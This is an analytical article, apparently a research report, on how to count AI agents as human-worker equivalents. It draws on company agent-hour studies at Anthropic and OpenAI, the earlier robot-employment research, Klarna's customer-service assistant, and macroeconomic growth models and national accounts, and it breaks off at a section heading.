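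Companies have begun to announce their own counts. In January 2026, Bob Sternfels, the head of the consulting firm McKinsey, said that its workforce of 60,000 consisted of 40,000 people and 20,000 agents. Adding the two makes sense only if an agent is something like an employee. The 20,000 agents supply the hours of 500 full-time employees if each is a tool that staff use for an hour a week, and of 84,000 if they all run without stopping.

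Industry projections have the same problem, and many come from firms that benefit from large numbers. Microsoft, which sells software for building and managing agents, sponsored and has promoted a forecast by the research firm IDC that there will be 1.3 billion agents by 2028 (*1.3 Billion AI Agents by 2028*, 2025). IDC's figure and Epoch AI's 1.9 billion measure different things, so their closeness is not evidence that either is right. Epoch AI estimated how many sessions a set of chips could run at once, while IDC forecast how many agents would exist.

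Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, in which 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey also estimated that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of economic value in the United States by 2030. Staufer and colleagues warn that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. The survey is still useful evidence that interest is widespread, but a company trying out one agent counts the same towards the 62% as a company running 10,000.

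### The robot precedent

Economists have successfully used a count of machines before. The agreed international definition of an industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm or similar device that can move along at least three axes and do more than one job. The International Federation of Robotics collects sales figures from manufacturers and estimates how many robots are in use by assuming that each lasts 12 years. The federation represents the robot industry, so a body with a commercial interest can produce a usable count when there is an agreed definition of what it counts.

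Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used these figures in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) to estimate how robots affected American workers between 1990 and 2007. They compared 722 local labour markets, which differed in how many of their jobs were in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as car manufacturing. American firms might have bought robots in response to other changes in their industry, so they used robot adoption in European countries to isolate the part of American adoption due to advances in the technology.

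"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If about 60% of the population works, a thousand workers come from a population of about 1,670, and 0.2% of that is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. The area where a firm installed the robot lost about six jobs, but cheaper goods created some work elsewhere.

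A good count did not settle whether robots reduce employment. *Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, used the federation's data for 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, though the share of work done by low-skilled workers fell. Still, both teams could debate the effect of robots without first having to settle how many there were.

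Counting robots worked because a robot is a large, expensive machine that stays in one factory for years. Economists knew which industry had bought it and could compare places that had many robots with places that had few. A welding robot also can't start other robots. And the robots of 2007 were similar enough to those of 1993 for an average effect per robot to be useful.

Agents meet few of these conditions. A session may last six minutes, and it can run in a data centre in one country for a customer in another. The AI company knows which account started it, but economists usually don't know the customer's industry or location. Counting agent-hours would remove the problem of helpers, and AI companies could publish the totals by industry and region. Economists could then estimate how many jobs are gained or lost for every thousand agent-hours, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did for robots. This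 would let them estimate a human equivalent from changes in employment instead of choosing one in advance.

The estimate would go out of date much faster, though. Acemoglu and Restrepo published their results in 2020, mainly from data that ended in 2007. The length of task that AI agents can complete has recently been doubling every 3.6 months, so by the end of even a one-year study, new agents could handle tasks ten times as long as the agents studied could.

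## Agent hours and output measured inside companies

Economists rarely know which industry an agent is working for, but an employer can record its agents, its staff and their output together. Anthropic and OpenAI published such figures in autumn 2026. Forecasters can use them to check how much human work an hour of agent time replaces, at least inside those two companies.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

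*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines the company's personnel records with logs of AI use and measures of output for several jobs. It also draws on staff surveys, calendars, Slack activity, interviewers' scorecards for job applicants, and interviews with 17 employees. An earlier Anthropic study, in August 2025, relied more on what staff reported in a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and in 53 interviews.

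By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research organisation and explains what went into the calculation:

- Agent-hours cover the time that models spend generating text and using tools, in sessions that an employee started. Helpers' hours are added in, and waits of more than 30 minutes are left out.
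- Employee hours are the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week.

The employee hours are therefore an assumption. One employee described "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible". If staff work 50 hours a week, the ratio falls from 6 to 4.8.

The ratio also leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, reports that the combined hours of both kinds of agent first passed employee hours in March. By August the directed agents alone were working six hours for every employee hour, so total agent hours must have grown more than sixfold in five months.

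Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). At six agent hours per employee hour, its agents work as many hours as 21,000 full-time staff.

### Working or waiting?

Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues had already excluded waits of more than 30 minutes from the ratio of 6, so reducing it by 80%, to 1.2, would subtract too much.

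It is less clear whether they also removed the shorter waits. The definition mentions only generating text and using tools as time that counts, which suggests that no waiting is included. On the other hand, a 30-minute cut-off would be unnecessary if they had excluded all waiting to begin with. The two extremes look like this, per hour worked by an employee:

| | Hours agents worked | Hours agents waited |
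|---|---|---|
| The 6 contains no waiting | 6 | 24 |
| The 6 is 80% waiting | 1.2 | 4.8 |

In the first case, each employee would have 1,200 hours of open sessions a week, or about seven sessions open day and night. This is plausible because people can easily leave sessions open overnight. The second case probably removes too much, even if the 6 includes the short waits. Helpers get their instructions from other agents and seldom wait for a person, so the 80% shouldn't apply to their hours.

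Excluding waiting time, the ratio is therefore between 1.2 and 6. For the research organisation, it is between 3.8 and 19 if researchers' agents wait as much as everyone else's. Across these ranges, Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its staff, but the agents' full-time equivalent could be anywhere from 4,200 to 21,000.

### What happened to output

Park reports that engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the company's software) per person as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues also found that sales staff were closing more deals and that the company was processing more contracts.

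If every commit represented the same amount of work and agents caused the whole increase, each engineer's agents would do as much work as 4.1 engineers did in December 2025. At six agent-hours per employee hour, an hour of agent time would replace about 41 minutes of an engineer's time. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Engineers can split the same work into more commits, and they probably run more agents than the company average, so the true figure may be lower than 41 minutes. Engineers in December 2025 were also already using AI, so they are an unusual standard for a human worker.

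Anthropic roughly tripled in size within a year, so changes in who worked there could also have affected output per engineer. Wilmers and colleagues therefore followed the same engineers over time. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions, and compared 192 adopters with 74 engineers who had not adopted agents. The comparison adjusted for each engineer's usual output and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents than the comparison group did.

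The study's main weakness, which its authors acknowledge, is that engineers chose when to adopt agents. Someone about to start a large coding project has a good reason to try agents that month, and would have written more code anyway. The 74 who did not adopt agents may also have had different work, or spent more of their time reviewing the adopters' code, which would make the difference look larger than it was.

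More code is also not necessarily more useful. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the software. Engineers were no more likely to delete or reverse the agents' code than the handwritten code. This is good evidence that the agents weren't just producing throwaway code, although bad code can survive because nobody has looked at it closely.

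Another of the company's measures suggests a much smaller role for AI. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The ratios above imply that agents supplied between 79% and 95% of the research organisation's working hours that month, so much of their time presumably went on work that a person was still leading.

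Anthropic's total employment kept rising while it used the agents, so they can't have been a complete substitute for the people the company wanted. But it hired fewer beginners, whose share of new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%, and about a third of its machine-learning managers said they had cut back on hiring because of AI.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, includes a similar ratio for its research organisation. In mid-August, its researchers used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day of human work. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. OpenAI doesn't say whether running time includes waiting, so the 3.1 may not be comparable with Anthropic's 19.

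Jungco (2026) recognised in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that people could take the figure to mean three additional researchers for each existing one. Popular AI (2026) objected in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure measures only how long agents run. Tunguz (2026) suggested that the ratio could be three simply because an agent runs for 24 hours while a person works eight.

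AI use also varied widely between people. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. If running time follows spending, most researchers had far fewer than the average of 3.1 agent-workdays a day. Fortune similarly reported that a few people ran many agents while most used them sparingly.

These amounts allow a test of the cost anchor. On METR's tasks, models do an hour of human work for a few dollars. At $3 an hour, $600 a day would buy 200 hours, or 25 working days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, put the median at $2,400 a day in October, enough for 100 working days. It is hard to believe that a typical researcher was getting the work of 100 colleagues. In real research, agents reread large amounts of code, follow ideas that fail and do jobs that nobody would have paid a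 person to do. The price of a successful attempt at a benchmark task leaves out most of this, so a forecaster who divides a company's AI spending by that price will get far too many workers.

OpenAI also measured how many tasks its agents finished, which comes closer to human-professional equivalents. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. OpenAI estimated these times, whereas METR gets most of its human times by timing people. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and if those tasks failed more often than the rest, the success rates are too high.

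The November report gives the share of tasks that agents completed without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the results for two lengths of task. The last column assumes a typical task takes a person three hours in one group and six hours in the other.

| Human time for the task | March | October | Hours of human work replaced per task, March to October |
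|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.8 to 2.1 |

The agents therefore replaced two to three times as much human work per task in October as in March. The median researcher's spending on agents quadrupled in the last two months of that period. Researchers may have been handing over more tasks, using more expensive models or running more agents on each task. Only handing over more tasks would raise the number of human equivalents in proportion to spending.

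The average for each length of task also covers very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code used to serve models to customers. A company that mostly needed such code written would get much less from the same agents.

The table doesn't credit agents for tasks they completed with human help. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, which could be a one-line correction or an hour of rescue work.

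OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per researcher was higher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But its computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

### Human attention as a limit

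The waiting at Anthropic and the interventions at OpenAI have the same cause, which is that agents need people. The effect on a count of workers is easy to calculate. If an agent needs *a* minutes of someone's attention for each hour it works, then

**most agents one person can keep working = 60 ÷ a**

An employee can spend at most ten minutes on each hour of agent work when there are six agent-hours per employee hour, and at most about three minutes when there are 19.

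Suppose an agent needs ten minutes of attention an hour, and in that hour does work that would take a person 40 minutes. An employee who only supervises agents can keep six of them working, and together they do four hours of human work each hour. Subtracting the employee's own hour leaves three human-professional equivalents. Giving the same employee 12 agents doubles the count of agents, but at any moment half of them are waiting for attention, so the company still has three human-professional equivalents. To get more, it would have to hire another supervisor or use agents that need less attention.

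Anthropic's staff seem to be close to this limit. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that, at 250 words a minute, even non-technical employees would need half of the working week to read everything their agents write. That comes to about 400,000 tokens a week per person. By the reading-speed anchor, a non-technical employee's agents are therefore worth half a worker, which is also the amount of labor needed to check all their output.

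People build tools to monitor their agents, or set up one agent to check another, instead of reading everything themselves. The share of sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, though Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the increase to the company's growth.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, fairly criticizes the study for never discussing whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent waiting for an answer uses hardly any computing power, so it costs the company far less than an idle employee. A company might reasonably start ten agents, look at the three most promising results and ignore the rest. It would have a high agent count and long waiting times, but it might be using its employees' attention very well.

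Agents still spend time waiting when no person is involved. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed every second of a night in which one agent managed others that were building features for an iPhone app. The managing agent approved the plans and merged the results, and two other agents reviewed each feature. The agents finished 11 features in 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time. Much of the rest went on software tests, builds and checks in a simulated phone. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

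Anthropic's definition counts tool use as work, so the time an agent spends waiting for a test to finish raises the six-to-one ratio. A company could cut its agent-hours by buying faster test machines, and its AI workforce would appear to shrink even though it got the same work done sooner.

### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

More hours and more code do not necessarily mean faster progress. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI development, although AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

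AI wrote most of the lines of code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so AI completed only about 12% of changes unaided. A forecaster could use either the share of lines or the share of unaided changes as the share of work that AI had taken over, but the capability index would not support using either to measure how much faster research was going.

AI may have contributed to progress even if the trend is steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, keeping the same pace takes more effort, and agents may have supplied some of it. Research could also be limited by the computing power available for experiments, in which case writing code faster would make little difference. In late November, The News International reported that the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor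 in the company's recent gains. His claim is hard to reconcile with October's finding unless the speed-up is very recent.

### Workplaces that do not sell AI

AI companies are unusual places to measure agent hours and output. Their staff know the models best and can use them without paying list prices, and much of their work is code, which machines can easily test. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell agents, so they benefit when people believe agents do a lot of work. Wilmers and colleagues published only totals and charts, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. But Google also sells AI and reported a much less impressive result, so commercial interest doesn't determine everything these companies publish.

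Evidence from their customers is less precise. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and often got the most value from AI after reorganising jobs around it. If that is typical, a company that only adds agents to its existing jobs will get fewer human equivalents from them than Anthropic does.

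The best-known claim in human equivalents from outside the AI industry came from Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024, it announced that its customer-service assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. In its first month, the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and got it solved in under two minutes instead of 11.

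Klarna did not include the formula behind its figure of 700, and the obvious calculations give different answers. A full-time employee works about 173 hours a month.

| Human time per chat | Full-time staff replaced |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes, the earlier time to solve a problem | 2,430 |
| 3.2 minutes | 700 |
| 2 minutes, the assistant's time | 440 |

The figure of 700 is therefore lower than it could have been, possibly because customer-service staff often handle several chats at once. If each person handled three or four 11-minute chats at a time, the assistant would have replaced about 700 people. The 11 minutes may also include time customers spent waiting.

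A bigger uncertainty is whether the assistant's chats were typical. People still handled the other third, which probably included most of the disputes and unusual cases. If the assistant got mainly simple questions, 2.3 million of its chats would have taken staff less time than the same number of average chats, and average satisfaction scores would be a poor guide to how well it would handle the rest.

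In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote customer-service staff on flexible hours so that customers could always speak to a person. It kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it raised its estimate of the assistant's work to the equivalent of 853 full-time staff. Hiring people was compatible with keeping the assistant, because the assistant could answer as many chats as 853 people but not all of them as well as customers wanted.

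## From a number of AI workers to economic output

A forecaster who adds millions of AI workers to a country's labour force can predict output from the total only if AI and people can replace each other at a constant rate across all the tasks that matter. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with Klarna's 853 full-time equivalents, which were not the same as 853 extra employees.

### When AI workers and people add up

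Economists often add up workers of different ability by converting them into efficiency units. If an experienced bricklayer lays 600 bricks a day and an apprentice lays 300, the apprentice counts as half a unit, so two bricklayers and four apprentices make four units of labour. Any mix of workers with the same total builds a wall at the same speed, so the builder needs to know only the total. But if apprentices can't build arches, 40 apprentices with no bricklayer still count as 20 units, even though they can't build a house's arched doorways.

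The human-professional equivalent is an efficiency unit for AI. A forecaster who uses it to predict output assumes that

**effective labour = people + (people each agent replaces × agents)**

and that the number of people each agent replaces stays the same however many agents there are.

The input to the formula is the work that agents do in a given period, not the number of agents available. A delivery company might own 100 vans, but any parked in the depot make no deliveries. Economists call the vans a stock of capital and the work they do a flow of capital services. Chips and agent capacity are also stocks, so Epoch AI's estimate of agent capacity for 2027 cannot be used directly as an input to production.

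For a whole economy, a constant rate of exchange between AI and people is a strong assumption. The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out when it would hold. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes ever more valuable, whereas supplementary work can stay fixed without holding anything back. While people are still essential to some bottleneck work, computing power and human skill can multiply each other's effect, so the value of one depends on how much there is of the other. Once computers do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, output becomes a sum:

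**output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace the people who compete with it) + output of the remaining human work**

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. The sum is valid because a person who does an hour of bottleneck work frees the compute that would otherwise have done it, and that compute can move to any other task. Each skill still converts to compute at its own rate. Someone whose hardest work would take ten times as much compute to replace counts for ten times as much, so the forecaster can add workers together only after converting them to compute.

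### 140 AI workers and 100 people

Today's economy is far from that point, because AI can do some tasks and not others. Suppose, for example, that 100 people are spread evenly over all of an economy's tasks and produce an output of 100. The economy then gains AI that does the work of 140 people.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, it can do so only to a limited extent. A hospital that doubles its scans without adding surgeons treats few extra patients. For this elasticity, the formula is

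**output = 1 ÷ (each group's share of tasks ÷ its staffing level, added up)**

where the staffing level is the number of workers the economy would have if every task were as well staffed as those in the group.

If AI can do every task, the staffing level is 240 throughout and output rises to 240. If AI can do only 20% of tasks, the calculation has three steps:

1. The 140 AI workers take over that fifth of the tasks, which gives it a staffing level of 140 ÷ 0.2 = 700.
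2. The 100 people move to the other four fifths, where the staffing level rises to 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125.
3. Output is 1 ÷ (0.2/700 + 0.8/125), or about 150.

Doubling the number of AI workers to 280 halves the first term in the brackets, but that term was already tiny, so output rises only to about 153. Even an unlimited number of AI workers would raise output only to about 156, because the second term would not change.

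| AI workers | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do 40% of tasks | AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 140 | 150 | 211 | 240 |
| 280 | 153 | 240 | 380 |
| Unlimited | 156 | 278 | Unlimited |

Output can depend far more on the share of tasks AI workers can do than on how many there are. With 140 AI workers who can do 20% of tasks, doubling that share adds 61 to output, while doubling the number of AI workers adds 3.

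In the top row, the first 25 AI workers add exactly 25 to output, whatever the coverage, because people can move to other tasks until every task is equally well staffed. At 20% coverage, the next 115 together add less than 25. A single number that adds AI workers to people is therefore accurate while AI workers are scarce relative to the tasks they can do, and increasingly misleading after that.

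If people can't change tasks, the sum is wrong even for small numbers of AI workers. The 140 AI workers would then raise output only to 121, and no number would raise it above 125. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment, automation and economic growth affect one another, lets users assume either that workers can't change tasks or that they can change freely. Real workers are somewhere in between, since an accountant can retrain as a nurse, but retraining takes time.

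The elasticity of 0.5 is a convention supported by little evidence. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses the same value and traces it to a 2019 estimate based on three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above it. At an elasticity of 1, the 140 AI workers would raise output to 176 at 20% coverage, and output would have no ceiling.

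The example also leaves out buildings and machines. If labour earns 60% of income, as Korinek and colleagues assume for the United States, and the amount of other capital stays fixed, a 50% increase in effective labour raises output by about 27%. The increase would be larger once companies had built more offices and factories.

Coverage doesn't have to stay at 20% either. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, measures a task's complexity by the compute a machine needs to do it. If the finite capacity of the human brain limits how complex tasks can be, enough compute will eventually cover every task people do, but if complexity has no upper limit, some tasks will always remain out of reach. In both cases, more chips can raise coverage as well as the number of AI workers, so the columns of the table are not independent of its rows. A forecaster who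 uses the number of chips only to count workers will miss the increase in coverage.

### Copies that repeat each other's work

A thousand agents that process a thousand separate invoices do a thousand invoices' worth of work. A thousand agents looking for a better battery may try many of the same materials. Economists who study research allow for this by assuming that

**rate of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ**

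with the difficulty of finding new ideas held constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they are duplicating some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

For GATE, Epoch AI chose a λ of about 0.4 for human researchers, based on the development of the chess program Stockfish. At that value:

- twice as many researchers make progress 1.3 times as fast
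- 100 times as many make progress 6.3 times as fast
- doubling the rate of progress takes 5.7 times as many researchers

If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers gains AI that does the work of another 9,000, its research workforce grows tenfold. If progress scales with the workforce raised to the power of 0.4, the rate of progress grows only 2.5-fold. GATE applies a lower exponent, 0.14, to research spending, because extra money doesn't buy proportionally more researchers. Doubling the budget then speeds up progress by only 10%.

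Epoch AI used Stockfish because it had by far the best data, and presents the example as weak evidence. One chess program is a poor guide to drug discovery, and a study of human volunteers may not apply to AI. Agents might avoid duplication by sharing a record of everything they have tried, but they might also duplicate more than people do, because copies of a model with the same instructions tend to have the same ideas.

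*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, allows for both possibilities by setting λ to 1 and varying how quickly ideas get harder to find as AI takes over research. The exponent for that rate starts at 0.45 and can rise or fall by up to 0.03. A change of 0.01 shifts the growth advantage from autonomous agents by nearly one percentage point a year near the middle of that range, and by up to three at the extremes. Nobody has measured the effects of thousands of AI researchers on each other precisely enough to choose between such values.

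Korinek and colleagues assume no duplication, yet AI-assisted research adds little to growth in their scenarios. In the most extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They assume that research budgets grow in line with GDP and that ideas get harder to find, and most of the benefit of extra research takes decades to arrive. They also leave out part of the feedback from better research to better AI, which could raise the effect, and call their estimate a likely lower bound.

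Copies of one model also share errors, which matters when a company uses some agents to check others. If every pair of copies has errors with correlation r, then for the purpose of averaging out mistakes

**independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

where n is the number of copies. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 copies are worth about nine independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. These correlations are only illustrations, and people who trained together share blind spots too, so the discount relative to a human team is smaller than the formula alone suggests. Using models from different companies should help if their errors are less alike.

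Neither discount applies equally to all work. Duplication is mainly a problem in research and other open-ended searches, while shared errors also affect routine work. If a model misreads one kind of invoice, all thousand copies will misread it.

### What the published models count

The four main models discussed here use different units to count AI and different assumptions about substitution, so their growth figures are not directly comparable.

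| Model | Unit of AI | How AI replaces people | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's GATE | Digital workers on each task | Perfectly within tasks AI can do; elasticity of about 0.6 between tasks | Above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks |
| Sytsma (RAND) | Full-time-equivalent agents, each worth 1 to 10 people | Perfectly, in all production | 5.8% a year on average from 2025 to 2045 (median 4.6%) |
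| Korinek and colleagues (Anthropic) | Share of work done with AI, and the gain on each piece | Perfectly within one piece of work; elasticity of 0.5 between pieces | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in 2030 |
| Restrepo | Compute needed to replace each human skill | At a fixed rate for each skill, once computers do all bottleneck work | The growth rate of compute, with no dated figure |

GATE calculates the number of digital workers on a task by dividing the compute assigned to the task by the compute it requires. Harder tasks require exponentially more compute, so the same chips supply far fewer workers for hard tasks than for easy ones. Counting workers by task is more careful than giving a single total, because a forecaster can see how the workers are distributed across tasks.

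*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and exceeds 30% at a coverage of roughly 50–70%. Growth can be this fast despite the ceiling in the worked example because coverage keeps rising. With GATE's default elasticity, going from 30% to 40% coverage raises the ceiling on effective labour by 48%. If labour earns 60% of income and other capital stays fixed, that could raise output by 26%. If the rise in coverage took a year, growth would be 26% for that year, but it would soon fade if coverage then stopped at 40%.

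Potlogea and Ho themselves consider GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The default settings also imply $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, far more than anyone was planning to spend. Growth is still 12% a year at 40% coverage when the model includes uncertain investors, developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who can't change tasks. But Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE assumes software alone can replace people in every task, when many tasks would also need robots. GATE's growth rates are best read as what could happen, assuming that coverage rises quickly.

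Sytsma compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. Annual growth averages 2.0% in the first and 5.8% in the second, compared with 1.8% without AI. Agent World has no limit on task coverage, so it corresponds to the last column of the worked example. Its growth is still much lower than GATE's, partly because Sytsma has the economy spend between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on computing hardware, whereas GATE by default puts about 20% of output into AI from the start.

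The number of people that a unit of compute replaces is extremely uncertain in Sytsma's model. The unit is a petaFLOP-day, or a day's computation at 10¹⁵ operations a second. One unit supports between 0.00001 and 0.01 agents, and each agent does the production work of 1 to 10 people, so the human equivalent of the same hardware varies 10,000-fold. If the hardware supplies one petaFLOP-day every day, an agent needs between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁰ operations a second. Even the lower figure is 100 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and 10,000 times what Davidson assumed for GPT-4. When Sytsma tested which assumptions best explained the difference in growth between the two worlds, the number of agents per unit of compute mattered most.

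Korinek and colleagues avoid that conversion by not counting AI workers at all. Their middle scenario for 2030 is built as follows:

1. AI is able to help with 30% of the economy's work and is used on 40% of that, so it plays a part in 12% of all work.
2. It makes each piece of that work about 57% more productive, a gain of 0.45 on the logarithmic scale they use.
3. Labour earns 60% of income, so productivity across the economy rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3%.

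GDP ends up 8.3% higher than without AI, because companies also invest more in capital. Economists can measure the inputs with surveys of AI use and trials of how much time it saves, without deciding how many tokens count as one person. The values for 2030 are still assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

These scenarios can be roughly converted back into numbers of workers. In the middle scenario, AI fully automates three quarters of the work it is used for and assists people with the rest, so it fully automates 9% of all work. That is equivalent to the work of about 12 million of the 135 million full-time workers in the United States. In the extreme scenario, with growth of 15.4%, it fully automates 27%, or the work of about 36 million. Epoch AI expects the chips shipped through 2027 to support agents with the working hours of at least 140 million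 full-time employees worldwide. If those agents were good enough, even the extreme scenario would need only a fraction of them, and it would depend mainly on whether AI could do the work and whether companies used it.

Restrepo's model describes the economy's long-run state but not when the economy will reach it. Output eventually grows as fast as compute, or faster if computers also do scientific research. In the latter case, if compute grew by 10% a year and ideas became harder to find at the rate Korinek and colleagues take from past data, output would grow by about 13% a year. Wages would settle at the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. The cost and value of an hour's work would then be equal, so the two economic anchors based on them would give the same number of workers.

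Measured in Restrepo's unit, people still have far more computing capacity than machines. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, 5 billion people of working age have a combined capacity of 5 × 10²⁴. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²², or one five-hundredth of that. If AI capacity kept growing at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would match the human total in six or seven years. At 10¹⁸ operations a second per brain, the highest figure Restrepo considers, it would take almost fourteen years.

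*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* also argues that physical work such as moving around and handling objects could take so much compute that people keep doing it for a long time, even where it is essential to growth. Labour would then keep a substantial share of income. Restrepo already lets the compute needed for automation vary from task to task, although the paper presents its argument as correcting an assumption that all tasks need the same amount. The disagreement is over whether compute will grow enough to automate the tasks that need the most. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead identifies the bottleneck as the cost of having people verify what agents do.

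Economists who forecast GDP directly expect much less growth than most of these models predict. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey in which economists considered a scenario where AI has advanced rapidly by 2030 and robots can run factories. They gave this scenario a 14% chance of being the closest match to reality, and their median forecast for US growth under it was 3.5% a year. They may have allowed for obstacles that the models leave out, or assumed that the future will resemble the past.

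### How national accounts record AI

A forecaster will eventually want to compare a prediction with official statistics, but national accounts have no line for AI workers. AI enters them in several other ways:

- Data centres, chips and software that a company uses for more than a year count as investment and add to the capital stock. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, classes AI as a type of software.
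- A company that pays for agents by the month or by the token is buying a service, just as it buys electricity. Statisticians subtract the cost from the value the company adds, and count it as revenue for the AI provider.
- A household's subscription is consumer spending. If someone uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday, the benefit is largely outside GDP.

Suppose a law firm earns $2 million a year from reviewing contracts and pays ten reviewers $80,000 each. It replaces them with AI agents, which it buys from a domestic company for $100,000 a year, and its sales stay the same. The firm now adds $1.9 million of value and the AI company adds $100,000, so their combined contribution to GDP is still $2 million. Wages fall by $800,000 and the law firm's profits rise by $700,000. Recorded hours of work fall by 20,800, because the statistics don't count hours worked by AI. GDP grows only if the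 reviewers find other work or the firm uses its agents to review more contracts.

Ten human-professional equivalents can therefore be deployed without raising GDP at first. Their effect appears in output per hour of human work and in the share of income that goes to wages. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, that share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030.

Models and the national accounts classify AI differently. Sytsma counts agents as labour, whereas Korinek and colleagues treat the work AI takes over as done by capital, which is closer to official practice. The choice need not change predicted output, but it changes which official figures a forecaster should check. If a model counts agents' earnings as labour income, a boom in that income would appear in official figures as profits.

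AI can also raise GDP before any agents do useful work, because building a data centre counts as output in the year it happens. Imported chips don't add to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports. A forecaster who sees faster growth during a construction boom should check how much of that growth comes from the building work before attributing it to AI workers.

Even a clean measure of productivity isn't enough to work out how many AI workers there are. In the worked example, output per person rises by 50% whether the economy gains 140 AI workers who can do a fifth of its tasks or 50 who can do all of them. To tell the two cases apart, the forecaster would need separate data on which tasks AI is doing. A forecast of the number of AI workers can be checked against national accounts only if it also states what share of tasks they can do and how much they should raise output per hour.

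## How forecasters choose a unit, and what the choice does to the forecast

As Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't publish an "AI employee count". So forecasters have to choose their own unit, and most explain why they chose it.

### The reasons forecasters give

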